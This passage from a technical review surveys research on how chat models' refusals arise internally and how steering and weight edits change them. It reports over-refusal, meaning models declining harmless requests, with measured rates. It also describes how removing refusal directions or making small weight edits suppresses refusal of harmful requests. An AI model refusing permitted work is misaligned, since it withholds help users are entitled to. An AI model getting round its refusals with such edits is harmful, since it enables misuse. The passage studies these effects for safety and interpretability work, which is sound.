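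| Model | Attention blocks left | MLPs left | Share of all earlier components | Effect kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 5 | 8 | 48.1% | 88.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 | 7 | 28.2% | 90.9% |
| Phi-4-mini | 2 | 9 | 37.9% | 96.5% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 2 | 8 | 28.6% | 100.5% |

The researchers also removed the direction only from the blocks they had dropped. This had almost no effect in Gemma and Phi, which scored 1.6% and 3.3% on the measure of suppressed refusal. Mistral scored 17.8% and Qwen 34.6%, so those two models have more redundancy. The selection of blocks is fairly stable. Changing the stopping rules moved the results by at most five percentage points, and a core of 8 to 12 blocks remained when the researchers broke ties at random.

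### Is a third of the components sparse?

Siu and colleagues call these sets sparse. On average they contain 36% of the components before the chosen layer, and each component is an entire attention block or MLP with millions of weights.

The effect also looks more concentrated in the selected blocks than the signal behind it. These blocks supply only 50% to 63% of the signal along the refusal direction, and the many other blocks supply the rest in small amounts. A threshold could explain why removing about half the signal produces nearly the whole effect. Suppose the blocks together write 10 units along the direction, 6 from the selected blocks and 4 from the others, and the model refuses whenever more than 5 units remain. Removing the selected blocks' share leaves 4 units, so the model complies, while removing the others' share leaves 6, so it still refuses. The selected blocks then appear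 to produce the whole effect, although they supply only 6 of the 10 units. This example is simplified, because real blocks also react to changes in earlier ones, but it shows how blocks could account for 88% of the effect without supplying 88% of the signal.

The set of selected MLPs probably also depends on the layer where the researchers measured the direction. In all four models, the set includes a run of consecutive MLPs that ends just before that layer, and these MLPs have the most direct influence on it.

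A second claim of sparsity is weaker. Siu and colleagues found that about half of the residual stream's coordinates, 51% to 54%, hold 95% of the refusal direction's squared length, and that steering along those coordinates alone worked nearly as well. This is hardly more concentrated than a random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions, which would have 95% of its squared length in about 55% of its coordinates.

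Reblitz-Richardson measured how much each attention head in OLMo-3-7B writes along the refusal direction at the last token before the reply, adjusting for how much the head writes along comparable directions. The strongest head supplied 11.7% of the heads' total, the top ten supplied 45%, and reaching 80% took 67 heads. The heads' total excludes the MLPs, which supplied 38% of the whole write. Editing the ten strongest heads would therefore leave more than half of the signal in place.

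Refusal is more spread out than the true-or-false judgments that Ahmad and colleagues studied, where one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the effect. It is closer to the recall of facts in GPT-2 XL, which Meng and colleagues traced to a band of about ten of the model's 48 layers. The evidence fits an uneven distribution across the network better than a sparse one.

### Transplanting weights

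Tracing activations shows which blocks write a signal, but not which weights safety training changed to make the model refuse. To find those weights, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (*Localizing Safety Alignment*, August 2026) copied weights from a safety-trained model into a model with the same architecture but without that training, then counted how many refusals transferred.

The experiments used two pairs of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, one pair based on Qwen and the other on Llama. Each test had 30 harmful requests that the safety-trained model refused and the other model answered. The table gives the number of refusals out of 30.

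| Weights copied | Qwen pair: TwinPrompt | SGXSTest | AdvBench | Llama pair: TwinPrompt | SGXSTest | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All attention weights | 5 | 2 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| All MLP weights | 19 | 17 | 27 | 21 | 4 | 17 |

On a larger set of 100 requests, again for the Qwen pair, the MLP weights restored 61 refusals and the attention weights 8.

The comparison is not quite even, because MLPs in the Qwen architecture have about seven times as many weights as the attention blocks, which is close to the ratio of 61 to 8. Copying a random seventh of the MLP weights would show whether these weights matter more or whether there are just more of them.

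Zong and colleagues next copied the MLP weights in groups of four layers, always adding the group that restored the most refusals. Layers 8–11 came first in all six searches, but this is not strong evidence for one location, because in two searches they only tied for the most refusals restored. On SGXSTest, five of the seven groups in the Qwen pair restored three refusals each, and no group in the Llama pair restored any. The researchers broke these ties by counting other safe answers. On the set of 100 requests, layers 8–11 were only slightly ahead, restoring 13 refusals while the next-best group restored 11.

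Adding more safety-trained weights didn't always increase refusals. In the 100-request test, refusals rose from 13 to 29, 42, 52, 54 and 64 as the researchers added groups of weights, then fell to 61 with the last group. Something similar happened in five of the six original searches. In the Llama pair, adding a seventh group cut refusals on SGXSTest from 8 to 4. Training adjusts all the layers together, so a layer's new weights may work properly only alongside certain other layers' new weights. This makes it misleading to credit each layer with a separate share of refusal.

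The Qwen-based model with transplanted MLPs also refused harmless requests. In a companion test of 100 harmless requests selected to reveal over-refusal, it refused 33, while the model with transplanted attention weights refused 2. The Llama pair showed little over-refusal, so the effect may depend on how the developers trained the model.

### What the decision depends on

Reblitz-Richardson tested whether refusal in OLMo-3-7B draws on the model's ability to judge whether an action is right or wrong. The test used 42 pairs of matched requests, such as one about embezzling an employer's money and one about managing it honestly. Reblitz-Richardson copied activations from one request in each pair to the other and measured how far the model's refusal signal moved, then repeated this with only the part of the activations along certain moral directions. These directions came from comparing morally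 loaded text with neutral text. A similar test measured the effect on the model's moral judgments. Each score is the effect of copying only that part, as a fraction of the effect of copying the full activations.

| Moral directions copied | Effect on refusal | Effect on moral judgment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| 8 | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| 16 | 0.24 | 0.66 |

The effect on moral judgment kept growing as more moral directions were copied, while the effect on refusal stopped growing at about 0.25. Copying one direction that separates harmful from harmless requests had an effect of 0.33 on refusal, more than copying all 16 moral directions. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that OLMo's refusals depend on a narrow signal of harm and make little use of the model's broader moral knowledge.

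The first half of that conclusion calls for caution because 0.33 is only a third of the full effect, and the experiment doesn't account for the rest. The sample is also small. The 95% confidence interval for the overall difference between judgment and refusal runs from −0.07 to 0.39, and the study estimates that resolving this difference would take about 140 pairs.

Other models don't all follow the same pattern. In Llama-3.1-8B, the moral directions had an effect of 0.85 on refusal and 0.79 on judgment, so refusal in that model seems to depend on moral content in general. The result for Qwen2.5-7B was unclear. In GPT-OSS-20B, the refusal direction resembled the harm direction, but Reblitz-Richardson didn't run the copying experiment on that model.

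The same study found that refusal is mostly a product of post-training. OLMo's developers released checkpoints from throughout its training, so Reblitz-Richardson could compare the final refusal direction with the nearest equivalent in the model before post-training. The cosine similarity between the two was 0.155, which corresponds to an angle of about 81 degrees. Chance could plausibly produce a cosine of up to about 0.07, so the directions are related, but only weakly. The model's moral directions were almost complete by the end of pretraining, and post-training rotated them by only about 40 degrees. This agrees with Du's finding that post-training changes the marker of refusal much more than the marker of truthfulness.

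Evidence from more models comes from Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*. They compared 18 models before and after post-training, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They converted the residual stream at each point into scores z for possible next tokens and computed

S = log Σ exp(z) over refusal words − log Σ exp(z) over compliance words.

A block's contribution to refusal is S after the block minus S before it. The researchers averaged this over harmful requests and subtracted the average over harmless ones, so a block that pushed every reply equally toward refusal would score zero.

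Post-training increased the total contribution of the MLPs in all 18 models and of the attention blocks in 12. But it didn't generally make harmful requests easier to distinguish from harmless ones in the blocks' outputs. The models already represented the two differently before post-training, which mainly trained them to use that difference when responding.

### Why attention and MLPs both get credit

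The studies seem to disagree about which kind of block produces refusal.

| Study | Measure | Attention | MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siu and colleagues | Contribution to a refusal direction at one layer | Largest single contributions | Smaller contributions, but more blocks selected |
| Zong and colleagues | Refusals restored by copied weights, out of 100 | 8 | 61 |
| Reblitz-Richardson | Share of the refusal signal at the last token before the reply | Most of it | 38% |
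| Weng and colleagues | Push toward refusal words after post-training | Smaller in all 18 models | Larger in all 18 models |

Much of the disagreement disappears once we distinguish the components that write a signal from those that store what training changed. An MLP processes each token separately, so information about the user's request can reach the last tokens before the reply only through attention. Attention blocks must therefore write a large difference between harmful and harmless requests at those tokens, even in a model that never refuses. A direction found by subtracting average activations for the two kinds of request will include that difference.

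Tracing activations and transplanting weights can attribute refusal to different parts of the same network, and both can be right. Suppose an attention head writes 4 units of "this is harmful" for a harmful request, both before and after safety training. A later MLP multiplies this by a factor g, and the model refuses if the result exceeds 2. Before training, g is 0.1, so the result is 0.4 and the model complies. Training raises g to 1, so the result is 4 and the model refuses. Copying the trained model's attention weights into the untrained model changes nothing, while copying its MLP weights makes the untrained model refuse. Yet removing the head's output from the trained model also stops the refusal. A researcher who traces activations will therefore attribute refusal to the head, while one who transplants weights will attribute it to the MLP.

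Weng and colleagues tested whether attention blocks influence refusal through later MLPs. While a model processed a harmless request, they replaced the outputs of some attention blocks with those from a matching harmful request. The number of harmless requests refused, out of 100, rose from 11 to 39 in Qwen3-8B and from 14 to 58 in Gemma4-12B. When they also reset a few later MLPs to their original outputs, refusals fell to 14 and 16. So in these two models, the attention blocks influenced refusal largely through those MLPs. In Qwen3.5-9B, however, replacing the attention outputs didn't change the number of refusals.

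On separate requests, resetting the selected MLPs undid 27% to 83% of the shift in the refusal score in three models. As a control, resetting attention blocks at the same layers undid at most 19%, and in two models it made the shift larger. This supports a special role for MLPs. In a second control, however, resetting random later MLPs also undid part of the shift. For harmless requests in Gemma, it undid 74%, compared with 82% for the selected MLPs, and in Qwen3-8B it undid 30%, compared with 65%. The evidence that MLPs in general produce the step from harm to refusal is therefore stronger than the evidence that a few specific MLPs do.

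Refusal doesn't require attention. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* examines Falcon-Mamba-7B, which passes information between tokens by updating a running state instead of using attention. A rotation of the activation space was enough to transfer the refusal signal from a transformer to this model, where it still controlled refusal. Harmfulness was easiest to detect in the output of the component that combines information across tokens, as attention does in a transformer.

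### The middle or the end?

Which layers produce refusal is less settled than the division of labor. Zong and colleagues point to layers 8–11 in models with 28 or 32 layers. Weng and colleagues find that after post-training, the final quarter of the network typically supplies 64% of the MLPs' positive contribution to refusal, up from 23% before.

Both could be true if middle layers determine whether the model refuses and late layers determine the wording. Weng and colleagues' score counts only what is already readable as refusal words, so it favors late layers and could miss a decision that a middle layer makes in a form readable only later. By the same score, the push toward refusal in six models that reason before answering stays weak during the reasoning and jumps just before the answer.

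*C-ΔΘ* (2026) fits less well with these results. It estimates how much each MLP output channel in Llama-3.1-8B contributes to refusal, and finds the top 20% of channels mostly in layers 1–6 and the last layer, with few in between. In Zong and colleagues' Llama pair, which has the same architecture, layers 8–11 ranked highest. The models had different safety training, and the methods also differed. *C-ΔΘ* estimates the effect of channels within a model, while Zong and colleagues move weights between models. Nobody has yet run both methods on the same model, so a developer can't look up which layers produce refusal in Llama-3.1-8B.

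### Refusing for safety and refusing for lack of knowledge

A model may also decline because it doesn't know the answer. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked whether these refusals use the same mechanism as safety refusals. In September they published 213 sets of four similar requests. In each set, one request concerns something fictional or unverifiable, one concerns something real but sensitive, and the other two are versions of these that the model can properly answer. A request for a phone number might name an invented person, a private individual or a public business.

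The researchers tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, along with versions they had trained further to refuse on both grounds. For each kind of refusal, they subtracted the activations for the answerable version of each prompt from those for the refused version. The two resulting directions were most similar between a quarter and halfway through the network, where their cosine similarity was 0.70 to 0.79.

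Son and colleagues also report that each direction has a component of 0.92 to 0.95 along the line halfway between them. These values follow from the cosine between the directions, so they are no further evidence of a shared mechanism. Two unit vectors with cosine c each have a component of √((1 + c)/2) along that line, which is 0.92 for a cosine of 0.70, 0.95 for 0.79, and 0.71 even for perpendicular vectors.

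Better evidence comes from classifiers trained on one kind of refusal and tested on the other. A classifier trained on safety refusals also separated knowledge refusals from answerable requests with 80% to 86% accuracy. A classifier trained on knowledge refusals was only 58% to 63% accurate on safety refusals, when guessing would give 50%. Son and colleagues infer that safety refusals rely more on the shared part, while knowledge refusals rely more on a separate check of whether the model can answer. Alternatively, the knowledge classifier may have learned mainly to spot invented names, which would not help it recognize sensitive requests.

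Refusals for safety and refusals for lack of information separate most clearly in the last layers. There, the direction they share favors words such as "sorry" and "regret", and the difference between their two directions contrasts words such as "illegal" and "privacy" with words about what is currently available. Son and colleagues describe this as committing to a refusal first and specifying the reason later. When they steered one of their examples along the parts that the two directions don't share, the stated reason switched between lack of information and safety.

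Adding either full direction generally made the models refuse more answerable requests, though the increase was large in Llama and small in Gemma. If subtraction has the opposite effect, a developer who weakens the shared part to reduce over-refusal may also make the model more likely to invent a phone number for someone who doesn't exist. Son and colleagues didn't test subtraction, so the size of that risk is unknown.

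## What can current edits do to refusals?

Current edits can make a chat model refuse more or less often, and they can change how it words a refusal. They are much worse at changing which requests it refuses. Edits that make a model decline more harmful requests usually make it decline more harmless ones too, and edits that reduce these mistaken refusals usually remove some correct ones.

Steering a model to refuse more harmful requests can also make it refuse more harmless ones, as a simple threshold model shows. Suppose a model refuses whenever an internal score is above 0, and the scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centered on 1 for harmful requests and on −2 for harmless ones. The model then refuses 84% of harmful requests and 2% of harmless ones. Steering that adds 1 to every score raises these figures to 98% and 16%, an increase of about 14 percentage points each.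 Since most requests to a chatbot are harmless, that is usually a bad tradeoff. An edit can avoid it only by moving the two curves further apart.

### Refusing more reliably

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared eleven kinds of refusal in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*. Some concerned safety, such as declining to help with a crime. Others concerned incomplete questions, things a model can't do, or harmless requests that sound dangerous. For each kind, they computed a direction by subtracting the average activations for ordinary harmless prompts from those for prompts of that kind. In Gemma-2-9B, the directions were clearly distinct, with typical cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 and a few pairs close to perpendicular. If some of these directions separated harmful from harmless requests better than others, a developer could steer along the best one.

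Steering along any of these directions had much the same effect. The researchers tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 200 prompts, chosen so that each unedited model refused exactly half of the harmful prompts and half of the harmless ones. In 30 of the 33 combinations of model and direction, the steered model refused at least 90% of the harmful prompts and at least 90% of the harmless ones. The share of prompts handled correctly (harmful ones refused, harmless ones answered) started at 50% and never rose above 53.5%.

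Those figures come from strong steering, and any two edits that make a model refuse nearly everything will look alike. Refusal and over-refusal also rose together under weaker steering, which is a fairer test, although steering along directions unrelated to safety took effect a little more gradually.

To explain this, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which are separately trained networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. They looked for features that were active much more often on correctly refused prompts than on harmless prompts the model answered. They found a small core of features shared by all kinds of refusal, and a longer list that appeared in only one or a few kinds, such as terse replies of confusion or legal disclaimers.

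A little geometry shows how a shared core could make distinct directions interchangeable. Suppose each direction combines a core direction u with its own specialized direction sᵢ, all perpendicular and of length 1:

rᵢ = √c · u + √(1 − c) · sᵢ

The cosine between any two such directions is c. If c is 0.5, each direction has a component of about 0.71 along the core. Across the typical range of cosines, from 0.4 to 0.6, that component varies only from 0.63 to 0.77. Adding the same amount of any of these directions therefore moves the model's activations about equally far along the core. If the core determines whether the model refuses and the specialized part determines how it refuses, the directions will differ mainly in the style of refusal they produce. This account is too simple for the nearly perpendicular pairs, which should hardly share a core.

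Removing a direction shows the differences between kinds of refusal more clearly than adding one. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) found that after removal of the safety direction, models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of requests that were incomplete, ambiguous or beyond their abilities. It also found that five directions together failed to capture refusal in general contexts in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B.

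Another option is to steer only when a request seems to call for refusal. *ALTSTEER* (Kwon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) compared three methods that do this. CAST switches steering on when an activation passes a threshold, AdaSteer adjusts the strength to the request, and SafeSwitch uses a classifier trained to detect unsafe behavior. The table shows how often each model refused harmful requests from the BeaverTails dataset, how often it answered harmless requests that sound dangerous, and how many grade-school math problems from GSM8K it solved.

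| Model and method | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Math problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, unsteered | 74.9% | 93.6% | 74.6% |
| with CAST | 83.2% | 87.6% | 0.4% |
| with AdaSteer | 75.2% | 94.4% | 71.8% |
| with SafeSwitch | 88.8% | 78.8% | 73.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, unsteered | 81.4% | 96.8% | 82.9% |
| with CAST | 86.1% | 93.2% | 1.1% |
| with AdaSteer | 80.2% | 90.4% | 7.4% |
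| with SafeSwitch | 90.2% | 74.4% | 82.1% |

SafeSwitch gained about 14 points on harmful requests in Llama and lost about 15 on harmless ones, close to what the threshold model predicts for steering without a gate. CAST's gate misclassified many math problems as harmful requests. A developer who tested only harmful prompts would have judged both methods successful.

A weight edit can also be selective without a gate. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing*, wanted models to resist instructions to lie or to give sexist answers. To find the relevant weights for lying, they gave a model the same 25 questions with an instruction to answer falsely and with an instruction to answer truthfully. For each input channel of a weight matrix, they measured its average activity under the false instruction, n_F, and under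 the truthful one, n_T, and computed:

c = v · n_F − (1 − v) · n_T, where v = r/(1 + r)

With r set to 0.37, c is positive only if the channel is at least 2.7 times as active under the instruction to lie. The method, which needs no training, multiplies c by the size of each weight that reads from the channel and selects the highest-scoring 4% of weights in each matrix. It then shrinks those weights, deletes them or reverses their sign, whichever works best on validation questions.

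When told to give sexist answers, five unedited models did so 57.9% of the time on average. A standing instruction to be fair cut this to 30.2%, steering to 50.9% and the weight edit to 24.3%. The edit and the instruction together cut it to 11.9%. Edited models ranged from 3.4% for Phi-4-mini to 48.3% for OLMo-2-1B. When the models were told to lie, the edit worked better than the best alternative for all five, but for two of them the difference could have been noise.

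A fair answer also counts as resisting, so these models didn't necessarily refuse. The researchers rejected settings that made a model much worse at predicting ordinary text. This was a sensible precaution, since some models edited with DINM passed safety tests only because they had broken down. The edit works modestly better than a plain instruction, by about six points for sexist answers. Its main advantage is that someone who controls the system prompt can delete an instruction but not a change to the weights.

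### Refusing fewer harmless requests

Removing the general refusal direction to reduce over-refusal can reduce correct refusals more than mistaken ones. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, tested Llama-3.1-8B on harmless tasks that involve alarming text, such as judging the sentiment of a question about killing someone. They compared removing the general direction with steering the model separately for each task.

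| Edit | Harmless tasks refused | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 65% |
| Remove the general refusal direction | 25% | 20% |
| Steer separately for each task | 0% | 30% |

Steering by task is better, since it eliminated over-refusal and kept more of the correct refusals, but it still lost more than half of them. Few developers could accept that loss unless they used the edit only for tasks they already knew were harmless, as Maskey and colleagues recommend.

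One proposed explanation for the difference is where the activations lie. In the middle layers, activations group mainly by task, so a translation request that the model wrongly refuses sits close to the translation requests it answers. The step from answering to refusing is small and points in a different direction for each task. Averaged over tasks, the over-refusal direction had a cosine of only 0.41 with the general refusal direction at layer 17, so removing the general direction only partly suppresses over-refusal. The evidence is thin because all 48 over-refusals in the main dataset came from two tasks, translation and sentiment analysis.

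This account could be consistent with Joad and colleagues' finding that the over-refusal direction works like any other refusal direction when added. Mistaken refusals may use the shared core plus something specific to the task. If so, adding the direction would strengthen the core and make the model refuse everything more, while a targeted repair would have to weaken the task-specific part and leave the core alone. The effect of removing the over-refusal direction varied widely between models in Joad and colleagues' tests, undoing 4% of correct refusals in Gemma, 33% in Llama and 74% in Qwen.

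Maskey and colleagues also looked for individual attention heads behind over-refusal. They paired each prompt that the model refused with one that it answered, then copied a single head's output at the last token from the answered prompt to the refused one. Each of the three best heads, all in layers 29 and 30, turned only 3 of 49 mistaken refusals into answers. No head they tested reversed any of ten correct refusals. Steering layer 30 cut over-refusal from 55% to about 18%.

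The two results are consistent if over-refusal, like refusal of harmful requests, comes from many components. Patching a head changes one component's contribution, while steering at layer 30 changes the sum of everything written up to that point, so the success of steering there doesn't show that layer 30 produces over-refusal. A developer is therefore unlikely to fix over-refusal by editing one head, even the best one available.

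Training can address over-refusal more directly by changing the examples that a model learns from. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) traces many mistaken refusals to stock phrases in the training replies. If every refusal in the training data opens with the same apology, a model can learn to link that opening to alarming words instead of to harmful intent. Models refused fewer harmless requests when their training replies gave the reason for declining without the stock refusal, and Joad and colleagues report that this training preserved safety. It seems to improve the distinction between harmful and harmless requests, which ordinary steering can't do.

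Training also has side effects, which can depend on the order in which a model learns different kinds of refusal. When Son and colleagues trained models first to refuse unsafe requests and then to refuse questions they lacked the knowledge to answer, the models lost much of their general ability and gave fewer correct factual answers. Training in the opposite order largely avoided these losses.

Small edits can also weaken refusals of harmful requests, so a developer who releases a model's weights can't count on its refusals to prevent misuse by people who can edit the weights.

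### Refusing only certain categories

Some developers want a model to decline one kind of request, such as a request for a legal opinion, without becoming more cautious about everything else. Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, tried to do this by confining a weight edit to the MLP output channels that matter most for refusal. Their method, C-ΔΘ, has four steps:

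1. For each harmful prompt in a category, run the model once with the opening of a refusal after the prompt and once with the opening of a compliant reply.
2. For every MLP output channel, estimate how much the next-token probabilities would change if the channel took its value from the compliant run instead of the refusal run. Average the size of this effect over the prompts and keep the top 15% or 20% of channels, which hold less than 5% of the model's weights.
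3. Train two copies of the model on the same prompts, one toward refusals (θ⁺) and one toward compliant openings (θ⁻), while freezing all weights outside the chosen channels.
4. Add the difference between the copies to the original weights θ₀, scaled by a strength α:

θ′ = θ₀ + α(θ⁺ − θ⁻)

The subtraction cancels most of what both copies learn, such as a habit of giving short, formulaic replies to these prompts. It leaves mainly the difference between refusing and complying.

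In the best-known result, C-ΔΘ raised Llama-3.1-8B's refusals of harmful requests about crime from 42.2% to 83.6%, while refusals of harmless requests rose from 1.2% to 2.6%. After an edit to the same family of matrices that wasn't restricted to chosen channels, the model refused 86.0% of harmful requests but also 15.4% of harmless ones. Kasliwal and colleagues attribute C-ΔΘ's gain to its choice of channels.

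The advantage is much smaller when averaged over all five categories tested: crime, hate speech, health advice, legal opinions and sexual content. The table also includes a control that edits the lowest-ranked channels instead of the highest-ranked ones. Each cell gives the average share of harmful requests refused, followed by the share of harmless ones refused.

| Channels edited | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-4B |
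|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8% / 1.2% | 22.6% / 0.4% |
| All MLP output channels | 65.0% / 8.3% | 65.9% / 5.2% |
| Highest-ranked channels (C-ΔΘ) | 65.0% / 5.6% | 69.0% / 5.6% |
| Lowest-ranked channels | 44.7% / 1.3% | 65.4% / 8.2% |

In Llama, C-ΔΘ refused exactly as many harmful requests as the unrestricted edit and about a third fewer harmless ones. In Gemma, it refused slightly more of both, so it wasn't clearly more selective. The two methods also trained their edits differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of restricting the edit. The unrestricted edit used LoRA and ran for 25 passes over its data, compared with eight for C-ΔΘ.

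The results for the lowest-ranked channels cast more doubt on the claim that C-ΔΘ found the source of refusal. In Gemma, editing these channels worked nearly as well as editing the highest-ranked ones. In Llama, it produced far fewer refusals but also almost no over-refusal, so the researchers could have made the edit stronger. They used the same strength for both sets, which favors the set they had tuned it for. Wang and Veitch's experiment on truthfulness showed how misleading such a comparison can be. The method may still be useful to a developer.

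C-ΔΘ is also less selective between categories than its name suggests. In Llama, the channels shared by any two categories made up 54% to 61% of all the channels in their combined sets, compared with about 11% for random sets of the same size. An edit for one category therefore changed the others. On a separate benchmark, the crime edit raised Llama's refusals of requests for legal advice from 65% to 100% and for health advice from 50% to 90%, though these groups of prompts were small. A developer who wanted a model to refuse to help with crime but still discuss medication would have to check whether the edit also increased refusals of health questions.

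The edits had little effect on standard tests of ability. Scores on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, stayed within 1.5 percentage points of the original, and some rose. On GSM8K, the largest drop was 1.2 points in Llama and 2.5 in Gemma. Scores for following detailed instructions fell more, with a drop of 8.5 points in Llama after the edit for sexual content. Kasliwal and colleagues ran each setting only once, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance.

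They also combined the edits for sexual content and health advice in Gemma. Over-refusal fell from about 6% with either edit alone to 1.6%, which they interpret as better selectivity. But refusals of harmful health requests also fell, from 53.0% to 39.6%, and refusals of sexual content fell from 88.2% to 82.2%. A weaker edit would also lower all three rates.

Ordinary fine-tuning did far worse in their comparison. They trained six models on about 700 examples per category, all of them refusals. The models then refused 93% to 100% of harmful requests, but also 18.6% to 99.2% of harmless ones. This baseline is weak because the models were trained only to refuse. A fairer comparison would include harmless prompts with helpful answers in the training data, as safety training normally does. The result does show that very little training can make a model refuse almost everything.

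### Refusing in a different manner

Changing how a model refuses is easier than changing what it refuses. When Joad and colleagues steered models along different refusal directions, the models refused at similar rates but in noticeably different ways. Directions from requests that treat the model as a person made it stress that it isn't human, and those from incomplete questions made it briefly express confusion. Directions from safety datasets made it warn about harm or illegality.

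*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* measures how an edit changes the wording of Gemma-2-9B's refusals. Khindkar and Povarova distinguished content-safety wording, such as "harmful" and "illegal", from deflection about the model itself, such as "as a language model". They computed a direction from harmful and neutral requests and added it at layer 20 while the model answered ten questions about itself, such as what its system prompt says. Content-safety terms rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens, compared with 1.13 to 2.16 for random directions of the same size. The model still declined more than 80% of the time, and its text stayed coherent. For instance, when asked for its safety guidelines, the unedited model introduced itself as an AI assistant, while the edited model said it couldn't provide information that might harm others.

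Ten prompts is a small sample, but the change was consistent, with the median rising from 1.0 to 11.3 terms. The list of content-safety terms also included stock phrases such as "I cannot provide", so part of the increase reflects more formulaic refusals rather than more talk of danger. The reverse edit, which added a direction for questions about the model to harmful requests, had a much smaller effect, raising self-referential terms from 0.21 to 2.75 per 100 tokens.

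In the same study, this edit worked better at layer 20 than at layer 31. At layer 20, switching off features linked to harmful content weakened refusals of harmful requests but not of questions about the model, while switching off features linked to those questions mostly weakened refusals of the questions instead. At layer 31, the features for harmful content affected both kinds of refusal, probably because that layer's features for apologies and warnings are involved in both. Steering at layer 31 also damaged the output more. All of it had degenerated at three-quarters of the highest strength tested, while layer 20 tolerated every strength.

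Layer 20 may not be special, since the researchers tried steering at only four of Gemma's 42 layers, none before layer 20. In the smaller Gemma-2-2B, the edit raised content-safety terms from 1.72 to 6.37 per 100 tokens. However, only layer 12 gave a clear increase in coherent text, and only at lower strengths.

The layer-20 edit shows that wording can change separately from the decision to refuse, but few users would want the new wording. ALTSTEER is meant to produce more useful refusals, which give a reason and suggest a safe alternative. It steers only if the activations at the end of the prompt point along the refusal direction on average across all layers. It then adds two directions while the model writes. One points toward refusal. The other is found by subtracting short refusals from explained ones and removing whatever still points along the refusal direction.

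The strengths of the two directions change with each token i, up to a maximum length T of 512:

refusal strength = a(1 − √(i/T))

alternative strength = b(1 + √(i/T))

At token 128, for example, √(i/T) is 0.5, so the refusal direction has half its initial strength and the alternative direction has 1.5 times its initial strength. The reply therefore starts as a refusal and shifts toward suggestions.

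With ALTSTEER, Llama-3.1-8B offered a safe alternative in 61.1% of its replies to harmful requests, up from 22.4%. It answered as many harmless requests as before and solved almost as many math problems, avoiding the damage that the other gated methods caused.

But the share of suggested alternatives that were unsafe rose from 8.6% to 18.0%. The model also offered alternatives three times as often, so replies with an unsafe alternative rose from about 2% of the total to 13%. When the model was steered only toward alternatives, without the refusal direction, 24.9% of the alternatives were unsafe. Llama's original curt refusals may be preferable for a developer whose main concern is safety.

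Qwen2.5-7B already offered a safe alternative in 84.3% of its replies, and ALTSTEER did not improve on this (83.1%). Developers usually teach models to respond this way through further training, which takes more resources than steering, but Kwon, Lim and colleagues don't compare ALTSTEER with such training. They acknowledge that rewriting a short refusal in a second pass may produce better replies, but this requires an extra round of generation.

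## Can tone and personality be edited?

Researchers can change a chat model's tone and apparent personality by steering its activations along a single direction, and in two models they did so through only three attention heads. Lasting weight edits also work, at least for simple styles. But when a developer can describe the desired tone in words, a plain instruction usually works about as well. Standard tests of ability also often miss the damage that a strong edit does.

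### Extracting a persona vector

A persona vector is a direction for a character trait, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced an automated way to find one in 2025. Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, apply it to the Big Five personality traits in these steps:

1. A strong language model turns a description of the trait into five pairs of system prompts, 40 questions and a scoring guide. One prompt in each pair calls for the trait, and the other calls for its absence or opposite.
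2. The model under study answers 20 of the questions under all ten prompts, which gives 200 replies.
3. The usual subtraction of average activations, here over whole replies with and without the trait, gives the vector.
4. They steer with the result at different layers and keep the layer where it works best. A judge model scores the trait from 0 to 100 in replies to the other 20 questions.

To make the curt chatbot warmer, a developer would only have to write a sentence or two describing warmth. Vectors made this way work better for some traits than for others, as some of Feng and colleagues' scores show.

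| Trait | Vector subtracted | No steering | Twice the vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing | 23.2 | 45.4 | 97.7 |
| Nervous | 6.6 | 13.0 | 96.8 |
| Compassionate | 71.8 | 90.8 | 97.1 |
| Dependable | 68.9 | 93.5 | 92.7 |
| Self-interested | 4.8 | 7.7 | 20.8 |

Dependability and compassion were already so high that steering could hardly raise them. Self-interest stayed low even under strong steering, which Feng and colleagues attribute to the model's safety training.

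The same pattern appears in a much larger set of 53 traits, which Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) tested in two models for *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*. In Qwen3-8B, steering clearly strengthened 28 traits, 24 were already strong, and one didn't respond. In gpt-oss-20b, it strengthened 18, while 29 were already strong and five didn't respond. The model refused to write the examples needed for the remaining trait, "evil".

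Both models already showed empathy, so adding an empathy vector to either would probably achieve little. But Zeng and colleagues only added vectors, so their results don't show that default traits are hard to reduce. Feng and colleagues' table suggests that they can be reduced, since subtracting the compassion vector lowered the compassion score by 19 points.

Combining traits is less reliable. When Zeng and colleagues added two vectors at once in Qwen3-8B, both traits in some pairs became much weaker, even though each had responded well alone. This never happened in pairs that included a default trait. Both vectors were added at full strength in the same layer, so some of these failures may result from too much steering.

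These directions seem to exist before post-training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted vectors from successive checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B and found that they form early in pretraining and still work in the finished model. This supports the view that post-training mainly sets which of the tones a model has already learned is its default.

### Limiting trait changes during fine-tuning

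Fine-tuning a model for one purpose can change its character in other ways, even when the purpose is to teach it true facts. The model's earlier training made both new facts and invented ones improbable, so training it on new facts may also make it more likely to invent facts.

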